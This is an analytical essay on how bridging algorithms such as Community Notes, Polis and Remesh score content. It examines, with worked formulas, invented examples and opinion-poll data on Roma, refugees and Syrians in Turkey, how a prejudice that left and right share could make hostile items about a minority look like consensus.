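# Bridging algorithms when left and right share hostility toward a minority

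## What bridging is, and why shared hostility is a problem for it

Bridging is a way of scoring content by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other. Social media companies use it to decide which corrective notes appear under posts and have tried it for ranking the posts themselves. Public bodies use it to find common ground in consultations. Its proponents designed it to reduce division, and some of them also expect it to keep platforms from promoting harmful content. They reason that an attack on people will usually offend one side or the other, and so will not win approval from both. This reasoning is doubtful where both sides dislike the same group. Likely examples are Roma in parts of Europe, refugees in some host countries, sex workers, and the Rohingya in Myanmar. No published study appears to have directly tested what a bridging system does in these cases.

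### Engagement, bridging and its three uses

A recommender system chooses which items a platform shows each user. Most large platforms rank items by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, describes the problem with this as a feedback loop. People pay attention to threats and enemies, so alarming and divisive posts get engagement. The ranking then gives such posts more exposure, which gives anyone who wants an audience, including politicians and journalists, a reason to produce more of them. Ovadya grants that this account is simplified. Real systems weigh many signals, and researchers disagree about how much these systems add to division.

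He illustrates the alternative with a feed that has two articles about immigration. The first is likely to make readers angrier at the opposing camp, and the second helps the two camps understand each other. Engagement ranking tends to favor the first because angry readers stay and argue, while bridging favors the second.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal of bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. A platform cannot measure these directly from a post, so designers need a proxy. The most common is diverse approval, which means positive reactions to an item from both sides of a divide. Thorburn (2024), in a short summary of the joint paper, also titled *Bridging Systems*, calls it the most widely implemented approach and the one with the most evidence behind it. A system can identify the sides by grouping people who react alike,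 and the dominant divide it finds is usually left against right. It does not have to read the content, which Ovadya considers an advantage because platforms' software often processes the local language poorly in the countries where ranking does the most damage. But a score based only on reactions contains no information about whom an item is about or what it claims about them.

Ranking posts is the most ambitious use of bridging and the least developed. Facebook tested a version on comments. In June 2025 X began a small pilot for ordinary posts, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). X selected posts by their early likes and asked chosen contributors to rate them, hoping to use the answers to build an open source algorithm that identifies posts with appeal across different perspectives. Social Media Today reported that the ratings did not affect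 a post's reach at that stage, though X said they might later help "spotlight" such posts.

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X) under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to potentially misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note is shown publicly only when people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. Meta has since adopted the same design for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, as of September 2026 the feature was fully running only in the United States, and tests were beginning in sixteen Latin American countries.

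Polis is the main example of the third use. It is an open source tool for public consultations, and Taiwan has used it in making digital policy. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the statements of others. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that find support in all the groups. Officials may then see these statements presented as the common ground of a divided public, so a mistake here could matter more than one bad post in a feed.

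### The expectation and the objection to it

Ovadya was early to put in writing the expectation that bridging would filter out harm. He argued in the 2022 report that bridging may dramatically reduce the need for moderation, because there will likely be much less division and hate if they no longer earn attention. He had made the same prediction without the word "likely" in the blog post that the report grew out of, the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022).

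The argument treats division and hate as the same thing. This is reasonable enough when hatred runs along the dominant divide, as when the left and the right despise each other, because a post that feeds the hatred divides the raters and bridging gives it a lower score. But hatred of a third party need not divide the raters. In the immigration example, the third party is immigrants, and the two camps are readers with opinions about them. An article that both camps like could be a fair account of what each side fears, or it could blame immigrants for something both sides are angry about.

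In 2023, Ovadya and Thorburn objected to their own proposal that bridging may be "too neutral a goal", since bridges can also form around harmful opinions. Their example is a prejudice that some people on the left and some on the right share toward a particularly disadvantaged minority. They call this an undesirable form of bridging and conclude that designers may need to constrain the kinds of bridging that a system encourages. The revised version of the paper keeps the passage word for word.

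The passage is short, and Ovadya and Thorburn offer it as a possibility. They cite no case, do not estimate how often the problem would arise and do not say what the constraints should be. In the 2023 draft, they leave open which signals could show where bridging is appropriate at all. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that in a world with many divides, bridging some may make others worse. Shared hostility fits this warning closely, because left and right can agree on an item that widens the gap between both of them and the minority.

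Critics had raised a different worry a year earlier. In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, a response to Ovadya's first proposal, Clyde (2022) worried mainly that a system that rewards agreement could soften or silence dissenting views that most people find extreme, some of which move society forward. He also mentioned minority groups, warning that an algorithm whose decisions cannot be explained risks violating the rights that protect them in political debate.

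Ovadya's report answers only the second point. He concedes that heavy-handed bridging might stifle democratic debate or hamper necessary activism. He proposes research on telling constructive conflict from destructive conflict, and he wants representative bodies of citizens, chosen somewhat like juries, to decide what a ranking system should reward. He does not address a prejudice that both sides hold. The citizens' bodies would not obviously help with that either, since a representative sample of a prejudiced population will contain about the same proportion of prejudiced people and only a few members of the minority they are prejudiced against.

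Meta's Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews the company's content decisions, has since raised the same objection. Meta had asked the Board which countries it should leave out when it expands its notes program beyond the United States. In its advisory opinion, *Community Notes*, the Board warns that "misleading or harmful notes reaching consensus among majority groups may be published". It sees the danger as greatest where a system measures disagreement along a single line while the real conflict also involves ethnicity, religion, language or caste. The Board had only limited, mostly confidential figures from Meta and states that it could not analyze the program's performance. Its opinion lends the objection authority and explains the mechanism more clearly, but does not document a case of it happening.

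### Two failures, and a comparison with majority rule

Bridging can fail a target group, the minority that an item is about, in two ways. The system may promote a hostile item, for instance by boosting a post that calls refugees criminals or publishing as helpful context a note that repeats a slur. Or it may withhold an item that defends the group or corrects the record about it, such as a note debunking a viral story about a Roma family.

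A withheld correction is much harder to notice than a published hostile note, which anyone can see under the post and complain about. The correction looks like any other unpublished note, and research cited in several public comments to the Oversight Board suggests that only a small fraction of proposed notes are ever published. An outsider would have to look at the unpublished notes and their ratings to tell whether prejudice or lack of interest had kept a particular one back.

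Both X and Meta stress that Community Notes does not work by majority rule. Bridging protects minorities better than a majority vote in one respect and worse in another. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 600 on the right and 400 on the left, and 20 of those on the left belong to a disliked minority. An item passes under majority rule if more than half of all users approve of it. It passes under a crude form of bridging only if more than half of each side approves. The figures below are invented to show the logic.

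| Item | Approval on the right | Approval on the left | Approval overall | Majority rule | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at left-wing voters | 90% | 5% | 56% | passes | fails |
| Hostile post about the minority | 65% | 55% | 61% | passes | passes |
| Correction of a false rumor about the minority | 35% | 80% | 53% | passes | fails |

The right is large enough to pass the insult by majority vote, but bridging stops it because the left rejects it. More generally, an item that wins more than half of each side also wins more than half of the whole, so this form of bridging never passes anything that a majority vote would have stopped. A minority is therefore safer under bridging than under majority vote if one of the two sides is willing to defend it.

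The hostile post passes both tests. All twenty members of the minority reject it, but they make up only 5% of the left, so their votes lower its approval there only from 58% to 55%. Requiring agreement from both sides doesn't protect the minority when neither side objects to the post. The correction does worse under bridging than under majority rule because the less sympathetic side can block it.

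Real systems do not use this rule. Ovadya and Thorburn write that diverse approval means approval from diverse audiences, and they list the idea that it means approval by a majority as a misunderstanding. A real system might therefore promote an item that many users on both sides would reject, if enough of those who reacted to it were favorable. Shared hostility could then have an effect even if it were not the majority view on either side.

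### When a hostile item gets through

For a bridging system to promote a hostile item about a minority, four conditions have to hold together.

1. Large parts of both sides view the target group negatively. If only one side does, the other side's raters will tend to reject the item, and bridging works as its proponents hope.

2. People on both sides approve of the hostile item itself. This asks for more than dislike of the group. Someone who wants fewer refugees in the country may still recoil from a post that calls them vermin, and a rater who distrusts Roma may still mark a hostile note as unhelpful because its source is poor. On the other hand, approval can come cheaply. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that diverse approval requires only a positive reaction, without agreement on substance, so a joke about a minority could collect likes from people who would never endorse the claim behind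 it. Among the things X asks raters in its pilot, Axios reports, is whether a post is funny.

3. The target group's own ratings are few, or the system absorbs them into one of the two sides, as happened to the twenty users above. Had the system treated those twenty as a side of their own, the hostile post would have had no approval there and would have failed. Small numbers are only part of the reason why a group may count for little. Meta accepts contributors only if they are adults with an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, which may shut out some recently displaced people. The Oversight Board adds that unstable internet access and physical insecurity can keep whole groups from taking part.

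4. No content rule removes the item first. A content rule bars or demotes an item for what it says about people, however much approval it has. Meta applies its Community Standards, which forbid bullying and harassment among other things, to every note, and it says plainly that notes do not replace moderation. An open slur is therefore unlikely to survive on Meta's platforms, provided that Meta enforces the rule in the language concerned. A misleading crime statistic in polite wording has a better chance.

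A bridging algorithm can withhold a correction to a rumor about the minority when raters on just one side don't find it helpful, whether because they are hostile to the minority or because they believe the rumor. This can happen even if the other side is entirely sympathetic. A content rule that removes hostile items doesn't solve this problem, because the correction still lacks the approval it needs.

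## Theory: how the scoring rules treat a shared prejudice

The example with 1,000 users used a crude pass-or-fail rule. Real systems calculate a score, and how much a small group's objection counts depends on the calculation. Community Notes estimates its score from the full record of who rated which notes, while Polis multiplies agreement rates across groups. Both methods are public, so we can work out in theory how each would score an item that left and right both like because they dislike the people it describes.

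### The Community Notes model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original model, which Twitter's own researchers built for the pilot. Contributors rate a note as helpful, which counts as 1, or not helpful, which counts as 0. Each contributor rates only a small fraction of the notes. The model predicts the rating that contributor u would give to note n by adding four terms:

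predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is a baseline, the general readiness of raters to call a note helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this rater, who may be more or less generous than others across all notes.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of the note's appeal that the other terms do not account for.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note, which place both on a single line. If rater and note are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.

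The software finds the line that best accounts for the ratings, which on X's data is roughly left against right.

A computer then searches for the values that make the predictions fit the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor, so an intercept adds five times as much to the penalty as a viewpoint factor of the same size. Suppose that only raters at +1 on the line have rated a note, and that they rate it 0.5 higher than the baseline and their leniency predict. Either the note's intercept i_n or its viewpoint factor f_n could account for the extra 0.5. The combination with the smallest penalty puts about 0.42 into the viewpoint factor and only 0.08 into the intercept, so enthusiasm from one side raises a note's intercept only slightly.

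Publication depends on the note's intercept. In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 counted as helpful, one at −0.08 or lower counted as not helpful, and anything in between needed more ratings. X has since added conditions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the deployed system also requires the note's viewpoint factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. The system also runs several variants of the model, each with a single viewpoint factor. An intercept of 0.40 therefore gives a sense of the scale of the scores, but it is not the whole of the current rule.

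### Why shared approval raises the note intercept

Suppose that half of a note's raters are on the left at −1 and half on the right at +1, and that baseline and leniency together come to 0.4 for everyone. The penalties make little difference once a note has a fair number of ratings from both sides, so they can be left out here. The model then has to match two averages:

average rating on the left = 0.4 + i_n − f_n

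average rating on the right = 0.4 + i_n + f_n

Adding the two equations shows that i_n is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus 0.4. Subtracting them shows that f_n is half the gap between those averages. Four invented notes illustrate the consequences.

| Note | Left average | Right average | Viewpoint factor f_n | Note intercept i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate note about a mislabeled flood photo | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
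| False claim about a minority that both sides believe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Attack on a left-wing party | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Correction of a rumor about the minority | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.15 |

The model gives the false claim the same score as the accurate note because their ratings are identical. Only i_n can account for the shared approval, because increasing it raises the prediction for both sides on this note alone. A larger f_n would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other. The leniency term applies to everything a rater has rated, including notes on unrelated subjects, and the baseline applies to every note on the platform. *Community Notes by X*, an online explainer of the algorithm, describes the highest-scoring notes as those that raters call helpful more often than the rest of the model would predict.

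The limit on the viewpoint factor doesn't block the false claim either, because it stops notes that lean too far to one side and the claim leans to neither. Its factor is zero, and Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes with the highest intercepts tended to have factors close to zero. The correction also passes the limit but falls well short of 0.40, because the right's ratings pull down the midpoint.

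Wojcik and colleagues interpret the note intercept as helpfulness beyond what viewpoint and leniency explain. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) applies the same model to statements that people agree or disagree with, and calls the intercept a "side-independent measure of agreement". The second wording is safer here because agreement that does not depend on side can come from a prejudice both sides hold as well as from good sources and clear writing.

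The Birdwatch researchers warn that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe, and that a poorly sourced note may appeal to what people take for granted. Their model therefore adjusts for each rater's viewpoint. But it learns viewpoints only from disagreement among raters, so it cannot adjust for a belief that nearly all of them hold.

None of this makes the note intercept a poor measure in general. In the researchers' survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by the model were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who did not. The survey also compared how helpful Democrats and Republicans found the notes, and a note that both parties found helpful would have counted as a success on that comparison even if it misrepresented a small minority.

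### How little a small group moves the score

As in the example with 1,000 users, objections from the target group lower a note's score only slightly. Suppose the group's members make up 3% of a note's raters and all give it 0, while the other 97% average 0.9. The overall average is 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873. If baseline and leniency again add up to 0.4, the note intercept falls from 0.50 to about 0.47, which is still above the 0.40 threshold. The intercept would fall below 0.40 only if the group made up more than one in nine raters, or about 11%.

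A group's share of the raters can differ from its share of the population. Wojcik and colleagues report that most ratings came from people who came across a post during normal Twitter use, and that followers of a post's author were significantly more likely to rate notes on it. A hostile account's followers may therefore be overrepresented among those rating notes on its posts. But a viral attack on a minority may also draw in more members of that minority than usual, and they have a strong reason to rate.

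The 2022 version of the system had a further step that could weaken them. It ran the model once, gave the notes provisional labels, and then dropped any rater whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with authors who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters were meant to keep very low-quality users from influencing the scores, and they removed roughly half of all raters and ratings before the model ran again.

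A Roma contributor might have ten ratings that count toward this test. Four are on notes about Roma, and each disagrees with a label that rests on a prejudice both sides share. She matches the labels six times out of ten, so the system discards all her ratings, including those on unrelated subjects. If only one of the ten notes had been about Roma, the system would have kept her ratings. The filter is therefore most likely to exclude minority members who concentrate on notes about their own group, who are also the people most likely to catch a false claim about it. Andreou and Sirivianos list filtering by rater helpfulness among the features of the current system, though its exact settings may have changed.

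### Why a small group does not get its own axis

The mathematics also works with more than one axis. Each rater's and note's viewpoint factor would then be a list of numbers, one for each axis. One axis could capture left against right, and another could capture the target group against everyone else.

Designers usually decide whether to add an axis by testing whether it improves the prediction of held-out ratings. An axis can improve accuracy by at most roughly the share of raters it helps to predict, times the share of notes on which it helps, times the square of the error it removes. In an example with invented figures, a group makes up 3% of raters, 1% of notes concern it, and the model misses its members' ratings on those notes by 0.9. A left-right axis that corrects misses of 0.4 for all raters on half of all notes would improve accuracy about 330 times as much as an axis for that group.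 Because the two shares are multiplied, an axis for a small group that is the subject of few notes adds very little accuracy, however strongly the group's members feel.

In practice, researchers have also judged extra axes by how much they improve prediction. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second axis, but it cut the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept a single axis, partly because their dataset was small and partly because one axis was easier to interpret and replicate, though they expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. With far more data, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second axis did improve prediction and a third added little, but they interpret the second as trust in institutions. A division over one minority would probably improve prediction less than the larger disagreements on the platform, and so would probably not get its own axis.

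An extra axis would not be enough on its own. The note intercept reflects the predicted rating of a rater at zero on every axis. The penalty on large factors puts zero close to most raters, so on an axis that separates 3% of raters from the other 97%, the intercept would still mostly reflect the approval of the 97%. The axis would show that the target group rejects the note, but this would affect publication only if X also changed its rule, for instance by extending the limit on the left-right factor to the new axis.

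### Polis and the choice of groups

Polis scores each statement by group-informed consensus, which multiplies the statement's estimated agreement rates in all the groups of like-minded voters:

score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme estimates when only a few members of a group have voted. If no one in a group has voted on a statement, its rate in that group is one half, and if all ten members of a group reject it, the rate is 1/12 instead of zero. Because the rule multiplies the groups' rates, a low rate in any one group sharply lowers the product.

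In a hypothetical consultation, 45 voters are on the left, 45 are on the right and 10 belong to the target group. All 100 vote on both of the following statements.

| Statement | Agrees on the left (45) | Agrees on the right (45) | Agrees in the target group (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hostile to the group | 32 | 36 | 0 |
| B, supportive of the group | 18 | 9 | 10 |

If the software counts the ten as part of the left, that group has 55 voters. Statement A then scores (33/57) × (37/47), or about 0.46, and statement B scores (29/57) × (10/47), or about 0.11, so the hostile statement appears to be the common ground.

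If the software makes the ten a third group, B overtakes A without any change in votes. A scores (33/47) × (37/47) × (1/12), or about 0.046, while B scores (19/47) × (10/47) × (11/12), or about 0.079.

The reversal would be undone if a single member of the target group agreed with A, since A's score would rise to about 0.092 and it would lead again. With the votes on the left and right unchanged, the group also needs at least six members to put B ahead, even if they vote unanimously, because the added 1 and 2 reduce the effect of a very small group's votes. B scores slightly lower with three groups than with two. Counting the target group separately lowers the hostile statement's score but does not increase support for B on the right, where only nine of 45 voters support it.

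Whether the ten become a group depends on Polis's grouping procedure, which *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed. The software leaves out people who have cast very few votes, fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement, and draws a two-dimensional map that preserves as much of the variation in voting as possible. It then divides the map into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly. A group that differs from its neighbors on only a few statements may not appear separate on this map.

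Filling in missing votes makes this harder. If a member of the target group skips statement A, perhaps because it is unpleasant to read, the software places them on the map using the average opinion of those who did vote on it, most of whom agreed. In the public Polis datasets that Blair and colleagues examined, the median share of possible votes cast was 15.5%, so the software usually fills in most of the table. The filled-in votes are used only for the map. The score uses real votes, but the map determines which group those votes count toward.

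The choice of groups can distort results even with no minority involved. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis formula to approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election. In their dataset, 47% of voters approved of François Bayrou, a centrist whose supporters were spread widely across the political spectrum. The formula ranked him eleventh out of twelve candidates because of how the clustering happened to divide the voters.

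Organizers can avoid clustering by choosing the groups in advance. Remesh, a commercial platform for large group dialogues, usually works this way and scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group. In the example above, the hostile statement scores 0.58 if the ten are part of the left and 0 if they are a third group, while the supportive one scores 0.20 either way. Even a very small group can therefore block a statement, provided the organizers have listed that group.

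Konya and colleagues used this rule in 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a group distinct from Israeli Jews and from Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Counting only two sides would have placed these participants in one of them, by citizenship or national identity, and given their objections less weight. Every published statement had the support of at least 84% of each side.

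They also found that listing many groups could exclude good statements. When the list included divisions by age, gender or religiosity, a statement could fail because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, low agreement in one subgroup. To avoid this, they also admitted statements that did well on a version of the Community Notes model. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means that a statement blocked by a small group under one method could be admitted under the other.

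In all these systems, a hostile item's score depends on which groups count as sides. Polis determines the sides with a clustering procedure, Community Notes finds the line that best predicts ratings, and Remesh lets the organizers choose. Only the organizers can add a group because its members are at risk.

### What formal definitions of bridging guarantee

Blair and colleagues also object to relying on a single division into groups. In their framework, every comment in a consultation divides people into those who approve of it and those who do not. To judge how well comment x bridges, they measure its approval on both sides of each division and average the results over all the comments. They call a measure of this kind a mean split function.

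They prove that any measure of bridging must take this form if it meets three conditions, and that every measure of this form meets them:

- Additivity: if two sets of comments are merged, the score on the merged set is the average of the scores on each, weighted by the number of comments.
- Anonymity: the score depends on how people vote and never on who they are.
- Homogeneity: replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies leaves the score unchanged, so only proportions matter.

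The remaining step is to score x on a single division. Let w be the share of voters who approve of the dividing comment, and let a₁ and a₂ be the approval rates of x among those who approve of that comment and those who do not. Blair and colleagues single out two ways to do this. The first, pairwise disagreement, is 4 × a₁w × a₂(1 − w), which counts the pairs of people who both approve of x but are on opposite sides of the division. They show that, averaged over all comments, this is the same as adding up how often each pair of x's approvers disagrees about other comments. The second is a family of averages of a₁ and a₂, called p-means. At one extreme the score is the overall approval rate, and at the other it is the lower of the two rates, as in Remesh. For each method, they prove that nothing else satisfies a short list of further conditions, apart from multiplication by a constant.

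This improves on a fixed set of groups in that a small minority no longer has to form a cluster. If the ten members of the target group are the only people who approve of some comment, that comment separates them from everyone else, and the hostile statement A scores zero on that division under both pairwise disagreement and the lower-rate measure.

But the zero is only one entry in an average. Suppose that each of the other comments in the consultation splits voters either into left and right, with the ten minority voters on the left, or into those ten and everyone else. Under pairwise disagreement, supportive statement B overtakes A only if more than 77% of those comments split the ten from everyone else. Under the lower-rate measure, the threshold is about 56%. A consultation on housing or transport is unlikely to come close to either figure. The threshold is higher under pairwise disagreement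 because the term w(1 − w) gives uneven splits less weight. When the minority is one in ten voters, the highest possible score on the split between them and everyone else is 0.36, compared with 1 for an even split.

The framework has no condition meant to protect a small group. The closest is one that Blair and colleagues use to characterize pairwise disagreement, under which a comment scores zero on a division if nobody on one side approves of it. This acts as a veto, but it applies to one division at a time and disappears as soon as one person on that side approves. Their condition for p-means also works against items that a minority rejects, because for a given level of total approval, the score is highest when both sides approve at the same rate. It too applies only within one division, and the average can outweigh it.

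Other conditions do not protect the minority. Pairwise disagreement rests on a requirement that the score ignore how objectors are distributed. For a given set of approvers, the score is the same whether the objectors are scattered through the population or include every member of the group that the statement attacks. Blair and colleagues discuss an alternative from other work, which holds that large groups of like-minded, dissatisfied voters should be able to veto a proposal. They find no decisive argument either way and choose neutrality. The veto they describe is for large groups, and whether it could be extended to small ones is a question about proportional representation.

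Small groups are also harder to measure reliably. Blair and colleagues prove that when participants vote on only some of the comments, the estimated scores come close to the true ones given enough voters. When the smallest side of any division is the limiting factor, the number of voters their guarantee requires grows with the inverse cube of that side's share, so halving the share requires eight times as many voters. This is a worst-case bound, and the estimates held up with far less data in their experiments, but a comment that sets apart only a small group is the hardest case for the guarantee.

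Of the conditions, anonymity has the most awkward consequences. It requires that every vote count the same whoever casts it, which is fair in ordinary elections. In a bridging system, it also rules out giving people a separate say because they are Roma or refugees. A measure that meets the condition can register their objection only as a pattern in the votes, and for a small group that pattern is faint. Organizers who list a minority as a side, as Konya and colleagues did, have to give up anonymity in this sense and ask participants which group they belong to.

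## Surveys: which groups both sides disfavor, and where

The first of the four conditions for a hostile item to get through a bridging algorithm is that large parts of both the left and the right dislike the group it is about. Opinion polls can test this only if they report each side's answers separately. A national figure of 60% disliking a minority could mean 60% on both sides, or 35% on the left and 85% on the right.

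The threshold used here for calling hostility shared is half of each side. It is convenient, but real bridging systems do not use it.

### Roma

Roma are among the least liked groups in European polls. *European Public Opinion Three Decades After the Fall of Communism* (Wike, Poushter and colleagues, 2019) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 18,979 people in 14 EU countries, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. In 10 of the 16 countries where Pew asked about Roma, half or more of respondents had an unfavorable view of them. The share was highest in Italy, at 83%, while about two-thirds of people in Sweden and the Netherlands had a favorable view. Pew says people on the left were generally more favorable than people on the right, but the report's chapter on minorities gives no figures for the two sides.

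Pew Research Center's *A Fragile Rebound for EU Image on Eve of European Parliament Elections* reports such figures for spring 2014, from interviews with 7,022 adults in seven EU countries. Respondents chose one of four answers, from "very favorable" to "very unfavorable", and placed themselves on a left-right scale. In France, 54% of the left and 76% of the right had an unfavorable view of Roma. This counts as shared hostility because it includes at least half of each side, although the sides were 22 points apart. In Germany the figures were 31% and 51%, so most of the left did not share the right's view. Britain and Greece also had gaps of at least ten points, and only about half of all respondents there were unfavorable, which probably puts the left below half.

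Italy had a double-digit gap too, but its national figure was so high that most of the Italian left very likely had an unfavorable view of Roma as well. Pew found 85% of Italians unfavorable, leaving 15% who gave any other answer. Even if all of that 15% had been on the left, they would have made up half of the left only if the left was no more than 30% of the sample, and some of them must have been in the center or on the right.

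The French result did not last. In Pew's next survey, 56% of the French left had a favorable view of Roma, so at most 44% can have had an unfavorable one, while three-quarters of the right remained unfavorable (Stokes 2015, *Chapter 3. Anti-Minority Sentiment Not Rising*). Some of the drop in unfavorable views on the left may be chance. Pew interviewed about 1,000 people per country, and if 300 of them were on the left, the margin of error for that group would be about six points. The share of all French people with a favorable view also fell from 39% in 2015 to about a third in 2016, then rose to 50% in 2019. France is therefore better treated as a borderline case of shared hostility than as a settled one.

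Britain was more tolerant in 2015. Stokes reports that 65% of the left had a favorable view of Roma, while 49% of the right had an unfavorable one.

The Eurobarometer, the EU's series of opinion surveys, asks about contact instead of general opinion. Respondents rate how comfortable they would feel in a given situation from 1 to 10, and answers of 7 or more count as comfortable. According to the European Commission's *Perception of minorities in the EU* (2019), 64% of Europeans would be comfortable with a Roma colleague, but only 48% would be comfortable if their child were in a relationship with a Roma person. Both figures had risen by about ten percentage points since 2015. These are EU-wide averages, so they don't show whether left and right agree.

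In the 2023 edition, 65% of respondents thought discrimination against Roma was widespread in their country, a widely quoted figure noted by FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. It measures how much discrimination people see, rather than their own hostility toward Roma. Someone who sympathizes with Roma may be more likely to give that answer than someone who dislikes them.

The newest evidence on party differences comes from the Czech Republic. An August 2025 survey by the polling institute CVVM (2025) on relations between Roma and the rest of the population found that opinions differed by only a few percent between parties, except among voters of Freedom and Direct Democracy (SPD), a radical-right party. In another CVVM survey (2025), more than half of respondents expressed antipathy toward Roma. Expats.cz's *Brits, Ukrainians, or Slovaks* (2025) reports a poll by the institute STEM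 in which only 22% said they would accept Roma as neighbors. The published summaries of these last two polls don't compare left with right.

These results make shared antipathy toward Roma likely in the Czech Republic, but they do not establish it. The August questions were about how well Roma and other Czechs live together, what opportunities Roma have and how the authorities handle the issue. Groups that agree on those questions may still dislike Roma to different degrees. CVVM also describes stereotyped views of Roma as present but not particularly pronounced.

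### Migrants: divided in France, shared in Turkey

Hostility to migrants more often follows the dominant divide. Pew Research Center (2016) asked people in ten EU countries whether refugees were a burden because they take jobs and social benefits. In France, 71% of the right said yes, compared with 34% of the left. The gap was wider between party supporters, with 90% of National Front supporters and 36% of Socialists worried about the economic impact. In Britain, the figures were 84% for the anti-EU party UKIP and 35% for Labour. Immigration is also a central dispute between Republicans and Democrats in the United States, so a post that calls refugees scroungers would divide raters there.

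Poland was the only one of the ten countries where left and right differed by less than ten points on whether refugees increase the likelihood of terrorism. Concern was also higher in Poland and Hungary than in the other eight countries. Stokes found a similar pattern a year earlier in opinions of Muslims, with 63% of the Polish left and 59% of the right unfavorable. Pew found that opinions of Muslims and opinions of refugees, though distinct, were closely linked in every country it surveyed.

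The Polish left and right disagree about other subjects, such as the European Union. In a newer survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 86% of the left and 42% of the right viewed it favorably, the widest gap among the nine countries it compared. A bridging system could therefore use ratings on posts about Europe to separate the two sides accurately. If opinions of Muslims have not changed since 2015, the system would then classify a post hostile to Muslims as appealing to both.

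Poland also meets the condition that few raters belong to the target group. It had received only several thousand asylum applications in the year before the 2016 survey, yet 73% of Poles called refugees a major threat to the country.

Turkey has the strongest party-by-party evidence. For Istanbul Bilgi University's *Dimensions of Polarization in Turkey* (2018), researchers interviewed 2,004 adults face to face in late 2017, with a margin of error of about three points. The survey covered supporters of five parties:

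- the AKP, the conservative governing party;
- the CHP, the secular center-left opposition;
- the HDP, a pro-Kurdish party of the left;
- the MHP and the İYİ Party, both nationalist.

Respondents said whether they agreed that all the Syrians should be sent back to their country when the war is over. The table gives the share of each party's supporters who agreed, next to their answers on two domestic disputes.

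| Statement | AKP | CHP | HDP | MHP | İYİ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Syrians should be sent back after the war | 83.2% | 92.8% | 75.9% | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| The presidential system will bring a better future | 84.2% | 5.2% | 21.6% | 46.5% | 15.7% |
| Foreign powers started the 2013 Gezi protests to bring down the government | 81.0% | 9.9% | 28.0% | 66.8% | 25.8% |

The same respondents were deeply hostile to each other. About 70% would not want to live next to a supporter of the party they felt most distant from, and 79% would not want their daughter to marry one. The researchers reported the result on Syrians under the heading "Commonalities".

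A tool that searches for common ground would probably have picked out the statement about sending Syrian refugees home too. If a consultation treated each party's supporters as one group and applied Polis's group-informed consensus rule, without its small correction for group size, that statement would score about 0.49. The one about the presidential system would score about 0.0007, because almost all CHP supporters reject it. The rule would be working as designed, and officials would see sending the refugees home as a point of agreement in a divided country.

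This agreement existed even though the parties had different policies. *Political Party Representation of Anti-Immigration Attitudes* (Balta, Elçi and Sert, 2022) describes how the AKP government kept the border open to Syrians from 2011 until 2016, and how opposition to the government fed criticism of that policy. Yet in 2017, more than four in five AKP supporters wanted the refugees to leave after the war. By the end of 2022, about 3.6 million Syrians were living in Turkey under temporary protection, and about 200,000 had received citizenship. Most therefore could not vote for a party that defended them.

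The next round of the survey had a similar result. Arab News' *Most Turks want Syrian refugees to go home* (2020) reports that 86% of about 4,000 respondents wanted Syrians to return, and describes this view as common to almost all parties. Turkish Minute reports that a 2025 Ipsos poll found 78% of Turks thought their country would be stronger if it stopped immigration, compared with an average of 44% across the 31 countries surveyed. It gives no breakdown by party.

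Other Turkish polls show more division. Arab News' *Survey shows negative attitudes among Turks towards Syrians on the rise* covers a Social Democracy Foundation survey in which 66% of respondents wanted Syrians to return to their country. Only about 42% of AKP voters chose this answer, compared with more than half of opposition voters.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. The university asked about return after the war, which is easier to accept than return during it. Duvar English's *66 percent of Turks want Syrians to be 'sent back'*, which appears to describe the foundation's survey, reports 66.1% support for return in general and 82.4% if the war ends.

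People can also want refugees to go home after a war and still wish them well. The Turkish figures show agreement on a policy, so a post demanding return would probably win approval across parties. They cannot show how many of the same people would approve of a post calling Syrians criminals.

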